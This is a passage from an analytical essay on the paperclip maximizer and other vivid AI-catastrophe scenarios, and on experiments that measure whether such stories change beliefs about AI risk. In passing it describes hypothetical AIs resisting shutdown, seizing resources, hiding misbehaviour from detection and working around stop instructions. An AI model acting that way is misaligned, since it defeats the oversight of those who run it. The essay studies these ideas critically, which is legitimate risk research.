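This reader no longer suspects that any truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless. The first premise becomes 1.9 times as probable, so the conclusion should too. If the example also convinces the reader that most goals make resources useful, raising the probability of the second premise to 80%, the probability of the conclusion should rise to 9.1%. A reader who now puts it at 30% has raised it too much, unless something else has changed their view of the last two premises.

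The same example should affect other readers differently. Someone who already thought the first premise was 90% likely can raise their estimate of the conclusion only from 6.5% to 7.2%, even if they become certain of the premise. Someone whose estimate of the premise rises from 5% to 95% should raise their estimate of the conclusion from 0.4% to 6.8%, a nineteenfold increase. A large change of mind therefore doesn't by itself show that the example has misled anyone.

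The result also doesn't cover every risk from AI. In his paper, Bostrom mentions that the creators of a superintelligence might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, which would be dangerous even if they made no mistake about its goals.

### Arguments in disguise

An imagined case like the paperclip maximizer can change people's estimates of AI risk even though it is not an observation. Norton (2004) explains how in *On Thought Experiments*. He argues that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in a picturesque form, and that whatever people learn from them comes from premises they already had reason to accept, some of which are not stated in the story.

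An unstated premise can also be false. In one of Norton's examples, somebody cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and then sends the rod towards the slot at an angle. Special relativity implies that moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. To an observer on the plate, the moving rod is shorter than the slot and passes through. But to an observer on the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod can't fit. The contradiction comes from the false assumption that the rod and slot are parallel for both observers, not from relativity. This assumption is easy to miss because it is part of the picture.

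The paperclip story assumes, without saying so, that the AI pursues a single goal without limit and that it becomes far more powerful than everybody else before anyone can react. Each assumption would look like a claim that needs support in a written argument, but in the story both are just part of the setup.

Norton also notes that thought experiments can come in pairs that support opposite conclusions. Bostrom's paper contains something close to such a pair. Just before the paperclip AI, he describes a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to rebel. Both are conceivable because an AI's capability does not determine its goals. The two examples don't contradict each other, since each shows only that something is possible. But a reader who remembers only the paperclips may mistake a possible outcome for the expected one.

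Philosophers disagree about whether thought experiments are only arguments. Tamar Gendler holds that they can show people how to revise their concepts, which she thinks a plain argument can't do. The paperclip maximizer may have this effect on readers whose idea of intelligence included good sense. But they could not work out from a clearer concept of intelligence how likely an AI is to have the wrong goal.

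### Turning the knobs

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, coined the term "intuition pump" to criticize John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language. In *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett said that these stories differ from arguments because they have no conclusion but make the listener feel that something is obvious. He thought that people could use them well or badly, and that the most influential ideas in the history of philosophy were vivid, memorable and full of holes.

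*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes a test for intuition pumps that Dennett took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The test is to vary every detail of the story and see which changes make the intuition disappear. A good intuition pump shouldn't depend on details that look irrelevant.

The paperclip maximizer illustrates the same risk if its goal involves sand grains or digits of pi instead of paperclips. Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't necessarily remove the risk. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes a version in which the AI has to make exactly one million. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

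The intuition that a paperclip maximizer would be dangerous depends on the AI pursuing its goal without limit and having overwhelming power. Suppose it only had to make a million paperclips and stopped once it was 99% sure of the count. It would check them a few times and have no reason to seek more resources. If it were no more capable than the people who run it, they would probably notice that it was ordering too much steel and switch it off. A debate about AI risk should therefore concentrate on those two assumptions.

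### When a concrete case changes the verdict

People can also give one answer to a general question and the opposite answer to a specific case of it. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe told University of Utah students about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked some students whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

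If Bill is fully responsible, then someone in that universe can be fully responsible. So the share of students who blame Bill should be no larger than the share who think full responsibility is possible, but it was about five times as large. Nichols and Knobe wondered whether students had lost track of the universe's rules while reading a longer story, so they tried a version with a single sentence about the murders. They also asked only whether it was "possible" that Bill was fully responsible, which matches the general question better. Half of the students said yes, still far more than the 14% who had accepted the general claim.

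In another experiment, which used two concrete cases, a clear majority said that a man who raped a stranger could be fully responsible, while most said that a man who cheated on his taxes could not. This suggests that emotion matters as well as concreteness. Nichols and Knobe lean towards thinking that anger stops people from applying their own theory correctly. They also consider whether people normally judge responsibility partly by emotion, in which case the answers about Bill would reflect their usual standard and the abstract answers would not. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, combined the research on this question and found that emotional reactions had little effect on beliefs about free will, so the contrast between the rapist and the tax cheat may overstate the importance of emotion.

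Someone might similarly agree that great intelligence leads to good values, then picture the paperclip maximizer and see no reason it should stop. They have found a conflict between two of their beliefs. The example doesn't show which one to give up, and their judgment of the concrete case isn't more reliable just because it feels more certain. The comparison is limited because the students were judging blame, not probability. The paperclip AI also arouses much less anger than Bill, so the tax cheat may be a better guide to how people respond to it.

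### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky warned against relying on invented cases. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned films such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They reasoned as if the events had happened on another planet and could serve as a precedent for Earth, even though they didn't believe the films were prophecies.

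One of his objections is that a storyteller can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody of a space adventure, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. A real author has to choose a weapon, and after a few hundred such choices the story describes only one of an enormous number of possible futures.

Starting with a story also skips most of the work of forecasting. Suppose there are 1,024 equally plausible futures. To single one out, a forecaster needs enough evidence to halve the list ten times. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* acts as if nine of those halvings were already done and only two possibilities remained. Yudkowsky thinks the greatest harm is that people rely on the storyteller's imagination instead of using their own.

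The paperclip maximizer has so few story details that it is less likely than a film to narrow a discussion, but it still can. People may argue about whether an AI would care about paperclips, or why nobody would unplug the factory, and never discuss the dangers of competing AI systems or of people misusing AI.

### Are current AIs anything like this?

Peter Salib and his co-author make a different criticism in the AI Frontiers essay. They say the classic arguments treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so they seem to have vaguely human goals. Salib and his co-author find it hard to imagine GPT-5 counting and recounting a pile of paperclips while it consumes the world. They also cite the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argued in 2024 that the instrumental convergence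 thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

The point about imitation affects the third premise but not the first. If models have human-like goals because they imitate people, their good behaviour comes from their training, not their intelligence. Imitation could still be a strong reason for optimism. In the invented figures, cutting the chance of a wrong goal from 30% to 10% lowers the conclusion from 6.8% to 2.3%, and thinking about paperclips gives no reason to raise it again. But the essay dates from May 2025 and identifies a weakness in its own argument. Reasoning models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way, and this could make their goals less human.

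Defenders of the example can reply that nobody meant it to describe a likely AI. According to Multicore and colleagues, paperclips suited the purpose because such a system is very unlikely to exist and its goal, unlike winning a war, seems to pose little danger and stirs little emotion. Readers can't blame the disaster on a wicked goal, so they have to look for another cause. In Nisbett and Ross's terms, the example is concrete but neither emotional nor close. This reply is a good defence of using the example to explain the first two premises, but not of offering it as a reason to think catastrophe is likely.

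The other two premises need observations. An evaluator can give a 2026 model the same task hundreds of times and count how often it cheats, conceals what it did or works around an instruction to stop. The evaluator can then change the training or the supervision and see whether the count changes. For example, if a model worked around the instruction in 12 of 400 runs, the rate would be 3%, and the evaluator could calculate a margin of error and compare the rate with those of other models. A thought experiment can't supply a rate, because its author decides the outcome. The measured rate has limits too, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a superintelligence might behave differently from any existing model.

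### Too silly to take seriously

Using an object as harmless as a paperclip can make the risk harder to take seriously. *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, an article reposted by Innovation Toronto, introduces the paperclip maximizer as a doomsday scenario that doesn't sound very frightening, and calls it "apparently silly" before explaining its serious point. A reader who stops before the explanation may decide that the danger is silly too. That would be a mistake, because philosophers invent odd examples for true claims as well as false ones, so the oddness of an example is hardly evidence either way.

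In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) worried that people would underrate the danger of human extinction because it has never happened. His evidence comes from people who live on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. When a dam makes floods rarer, people take fewer precautions, so the average yearly damage can go up. Suppose a town used to have a $10 million flood every five years, which is $2 million a year. With a dam, it has one every 50 years, but so many people have built houses by the river that the flood costs $200 million. The average is now $4 million a year, although most residents have never seen a flood.

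The analogy is reasonable, but people also overestimate dangers that are often in the news, such as homicide. People would tend to underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe because it is unprecedented, and to overestimate it because it is the subject of memorable stories. Neither finding shows which effect is stronger.

Yudkowsky also thought that vivid scenarios could lead people to choose the wrong protection. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent one country from attacking with nanotechnology than for a defence against such an attack from anywhere. Similarly, voters who picture a paperclip factory might support strict rules for factory robots and overlook measures that would help with any system that escaped control.

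Reassuring stories can mislead as well. Suppose an official explains that an AI is safe because the developers will test it, the tests will reveal any problem, managers will listen, competitors will wait and engineers will find a solution. If safety requires all five, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the plan has a 59% chance of working. If the plan instead had five independent safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working, and any one were enough, the chance of all five failing would be one in 100,000. Listeners need to know which kind of plan it is, but they may not think to ask when the description is fluent.

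### AI 2027 and the story of Sable

Two well-known works from 2025 take the opposite approach to Bostrom's and describe a possible catastrophe in detail. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, follows the development of AI month by month and has two endings. In one, the developers keep racing and their AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and remain in control. The group argued that working out a full story makes forecasters notice questions they had missed, and that specific predictions let critics say exactly where they disagree.

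The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Book Review*, the first part sets out the basic case that AI is dangerous, the second tells a story about how disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. The story is about an AI called Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that stories can be compelling in ways that "dry reason cannot", and that it is useful to imagine the future concretely. They add that the story isn't a prediction and that readers shouldn't fixate on it.

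One objection is that each added detail makes a story less likely, even though it may make the story more convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that detail makes a story less likely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong, but that Sable, the AI in their story, has many options and the story follows just one of many routes to the same end.

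This reply is sound if the other routes exist. Suppose Sable's exact route has a 0.1% chance. If all the routes are equally likely and no two can happen together, the chance of the outcome is 10% with 100 routes but only 0.5% with five. A reader who has seen one route can't tell which figure is closer. The routes also depend on some of the same premises. If there is a 30% chance that the AI has a goal that conflicts with human survival, the total chance of disaster by routes that need such a goal can't be more than 30%, however many there are.

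One way to find out which details of a story matter is to change them. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how the makers of a 40-minute video version simplified or dropped several plot points and made the AI more like existing systems. In the book, for example, Sable can reason in raw numbers instead of ordinary language, which the most powerful models of the time didn't do. This ability matters only if the disaster is less plausible without it, perhaps because people could then read the AI's reasoning and catch it plotting.

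Critics disagree about whether the debate has too many stories or too few. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by the AI company Mechanize, argues that the book offers vague theory, parables and the Sable story in place of evidence. *On Thinking About AI Risks Concretely* argues that people who worry about losing control of AI avoid specific scenarios, and so show that disaster is conceivable without helping anyone decide what to do. Both criticisms can be fair, because a story about Sable can help a government find a weak point in its defences, such as slow detection of a new virus, without showing that an AI is likely to release one.

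*AI 2027* at least makes dated predictions that could prove wrong. But a correct early prediction supports a particular ending only if the predicted event was more likely in a world heading for that ending than in other worlds. The two endings share the same opening chapters, so even if every event in those chapters happened on schedule, readers would have no new reason to expect one ending over the other.

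## Do vivid examples change what people believe about AI risk?

Someone who finishes *AI 2027* or the story of Sable may be more worried about AI than before. The worry could come from the vivid details, from the argument behind them or from hours spent thinking about AI. Only an experiment can separate these causes, and researchers have run few experiments on AI. Most of them measured how worried people said they were. Hardly any measured how probable people thought a catastrophe was, which would be a more direct measure of distortion.

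### One victim or a statistic

An experiment that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis comes closest to testing vividness. Ward and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft short stories about harms from AI, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers edited the stories to keep features such as length and tone consistent. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

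Concern rose after both kinds of story, but it rose slightly more after the stories about one victim, by 0.06 points on the study's scale. With this many people, the p-value of 0.016 implies an effect size (d) of about 0.11, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial concern. That is about as small as the effect Lee and Feeley found for identified victims in charity appeals.

Participants also rated how vivid their story was. In a mediation analysis, these ratings accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, while their sense of how much people could control the risk accounted for almost none. Ward and colleagues concluded that vividness fully explained the effect, because the remaining 0.02 points could be due to chance. That conclusion is too strong, because the margin of error for the remainder runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, so the part that vividness doesn't explain could be as large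 as the whole effect.

The analysis also can't show that vividness caused the concern, because the researchers could not control who found the story vivid. Some readers may have called the deepfake story vivid because it frightened them. Others may have rated both its vividness and their concern higher because they found the story believable. Either pattern would make vividness seem to explain concern even if it had no effect.

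The two versions also differed in content, and nobody read a dull account of the same victim, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of vividness.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only invented case, since the others came from news reports. Readers could reasonably find it more worrying than a story about a deepfake, because a nerve agent is far more dangerous. Their reaction is therefore not clearly a sign of distortion, even though an invented victim is weaker evidence than a real one.

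Ward and colleagues advise people who want to raise concern about AI to tell vivid stories, though they take no position on whether raising it is good. One objection is that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also learn something true. For example, a story about a cloned voice could make parents afraid of every phone call but leave them no safer, because it doesn't teach them to call their child back on a known number.

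The advice also doesn't account for examples that have another purpose. One thought experiment, in which somebody asks an AI for a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells, was meant to show that a technical problem is hard. The researchers point out that readers may struggle to see the danger in it, but it can show the difficulty without worrying anyone, and so can the paperclip maximizer.

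### More examples, or different words

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 experiment by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). About half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest saw the same definition followed by a longer description with examples. The description of scams, for instance, mentioned criminals who clone a child's voice and phone the parents for money.

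Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that the extra information had no effect, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The median person's average rating was 2.63 and about a quarter of people were below 2, so the standard deviation was probably about 0.9. The difference is therefore about 0.15 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about −0.05 to 0.35.

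That estimate is slightly larger than Ward's. Only Ward's result reached significance, mainly because Ward had more than four times as many participants, so the two experiments' results are much more alike than their conclusions.

The longer descriptions added information as well as vividness, and some of that information was reassuring. The passage on discrimination mentioned that human bias may be harder to detect and fix than bias in an AI. Such details could have offset some of the effect of the frightening examples. Most participants reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they may have already known many of the examples.

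Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, did more to hold the information fixed. They wrote two versions of several articles about language models and recommendation systems, one in human terms, such as how the models "think", and one in technical terms, such as the mechanisms behind them. The 718 people who read these articles answered questions beforehand and afterwards on subjects such as losing control of AI, replacing human workers and testing AI for safety. On 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions.

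Describing AI in human terms is not the same as describing it vividly, although a thinking machine may be easier to picture than a mechanism. The result still shows that changing the wording can have little effect when the facts stay the same. This is consistent with the small and uncertain effects of concrete wording in experiments on other subjects.

Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 37 for the change in confidence, which means the answers were 37 times as likely if people's views had changed as if they hadn't. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

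Some of this may come from the survey's design. The questions about testing and control were different before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so people may have found the later ones easier or harder to agree with. The question about society did not have this problem, and its answers showed by far the clearest change. But nobody read a duller version of the same warnings, so we can't tell whether vividness caused the change.

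### Experts and a dramatic scenario

People who work on AI might be harder to sway, since they already know a good deal about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI academics, engineers and safety researchers and gave them one of four readings at random. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

The first reading was an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The second was an argument by Stuart Russell, an author of a leading AI textbook, and the third was an essay by Bill Joy, mainly about the dangers of other technologies. The fourth was a neutral *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just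 turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Answers moved slightly towards concern, by similar amounts whichever text people had read, but none of the changes was clear enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts have firm worldviews that a short text can't shift.

The small sample explains the result at least as well. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in six. It would detect a difference as small as Ward's about one time in 15, barely more often than the one time in 20 that chance alone produces a significant result. The survey does make a very large effect of the vivid scenario unlikely, at least among experts who answer such surveys.

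The readings also differed in author and argument, so the survey could not have isolated the effect of vividness even with thousands of participants. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, perhaps because of his reputation. Drama may have put some readers off. One participant, when asked what was wrong with their reading, complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

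Field also found that 63% of the experts surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two premises that the paperclip maximizer illustrates. Among those who knew the idea well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning the idea may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have read more about it. If many experts aren't familiar with the idea, an example that explains it could change their views by informing them.

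### Headlines about catastrophe

Vivid descriptions of catastrophe might also do harm by drawing attention away from duller problems, such as bias in software that sorts job applications. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. They lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich.

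The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which is evidence against the idea that concern about one danger simply replaces concern about another. People were still much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

The survey is weaker evidence about attention, which Taylor and Thompson thought was the main advantage of vivid information outside the laboratory. A survey question about discrimination reminds people of it, even if a headline had just distracted them from it. A better test would have people name their worries about AI in their own words, count how many present harms they mentioned, and record what they chose to read next.

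Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to isolate vividness. Their headlines described different dangers, and a catastrophe may worry people because it would be so destructive, even if the headline describes it plainly. The experiments also measured concern, so they can't show whether anyone came to think a catastrophe was more likely.

### Messages about jobs and children

Some campaigners have drawn the opposite lesson, that extinction is too abstract to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so a fast-moving scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They recommend talking about concrete harms to jobs, children and relationships. They draw the psychology from research on other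 subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

In one test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

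The test varied the topic, so it can't show that concreteness made the difference. Losing a job is easier to picture than human extinction, but many people also consider it more likely and more relevant to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style. One of the more vivid messages, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme.

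The participants were also judging how compelling the messages were, and the 1988 experiments by Collins and colleagues suggest that such judgments are a poor guide to whether a message persuades people. A campaign could avoid this problem by showing each message to a different group and counting how many people in each group sign.

Rankings are also limited because some message must come last even if all 18 work. A low rank doesn't mean people are unconcerned. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

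Ashkinaze and colleagues tested software that made distant risks feel closer to people's lives, even for those with unfavourable views of AI. None of their stories concerned a catastrophe caused by AI, so it is unclear whether the software would also make the risk of extinction from AI feel closer.

The campaigners note that news stories about suicides linked to chatbots can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, through the availability heuristic. They still consider the stories useful for getting AI onto the political agenda, "regardless of how common they may be", which comes close to recommending distortion. Their evidence is that internet searches rose after one widely reported death. The increase shows that the story attracted attention, but nobody measured how common the searchers thought such deaths were.

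### Estimates of probability

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 did ask for probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of people who came to hear Soares present the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

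Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed where they were. The people who knew least about the subject changed most. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.)

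| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The changes are approximate, because people chose among seven ranges and the researchers used the middle of each. A rise from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, from 50% to 70%, while a rise from 41% to 59% would count as no change. With only ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, the fall in that group could easily be due to chance.

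The survey doesn't test vividness, because nobody heard a plainer version of the talk. There was also no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing it. The rise could have come from an argument, an example, Soares's manner or a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them started with estimates of 40–60% or higher.

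The pattern among newcomers doesn't show that the event misled them either. An argument should have most effect on people who haven't heard it before, and the experts had presumably taken these arguments into account years ago. But a striking story would also have most effect on first hearing. For someone at the average, Bayes' rule would require a change from 50.5% to 56.9% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Whether an hour of argument deserves that much weight depends on how good the arguments were and how many were new.

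An earlier project, summarised in *Paper Summary*, also asked for probabilities. It ran ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people, and showed participants media items about the danger of extinction from AI. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants gave a higher estimate afterwards. The researchers used a generous standard, counting any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect. If a quarter of people give a higher number when asked again and a quarter give a lower one, just because they are unsure, this method would count 25% as persuaded even if the item had no influence.

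### The paperclip maximizer itself

No published experiment seems to have tested the paperclip example. The closest is a pilot study by Wilson, in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk and reported how it had affected their concern. One text explained that AI systems can take their instructions too literally, like the genie in the lamp or the gods who gave King Midas his golden touch. It described a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever, and a hypothetical AI that resists being switched off because it has a nuclear power plant to design.

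This text raised concern least, with an average score of 1.24, while a story about people gradually losing control of AI raised it most, at 1.88. The other two texts covered experts' opinions and an analogy with a child who inherits a huge company. Differences this large among the four texts would arise by chance about 18% of the time, and comparing only the highest and lowest scores exaggerates the gap.

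Even if the gap is real, vividness may not be the reason. Like the paperclip maximizer, the genie and the power plant illustrate how a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour. In the story about losing control, companies train their AIs to stop misbehaving, the AIs learn to avoid detection instead, and competition keeps anyone from switching them off. That story gives readers more reason to change their minds because it shows how developers might fail and why nobody would stop the system.

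The Clearer Thinking experiment used an example similar to the paperclip maximizer. Its long description of superintelligence included a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, and which might take over every resource on Earth and prevent anyone from stopping it. Superintelligence ranked 13th among the 16 concerns. Travis M. reports the effect of the longer descriptions only as an average over all 16, so the effect of this one is unknown.

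A direct test would have one group read the paperclip story, a second read the same argument without the imagery, and a third read something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe and of each premise behind it. The story merely assumes two of those premises, that the system has a wrong goal and that people fail to stop it. If readers of the story raised their estimates of these two and readers of the plain argument did not, the imagery would have changed beliefs for which the story gives no evidence.

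The researchers should ask the same questions again a month later, in case the plain argument fades faster. They should record who had already heard of the paperclip maximizer. If the example's effect is as small as the one in Ward's experiment, they would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
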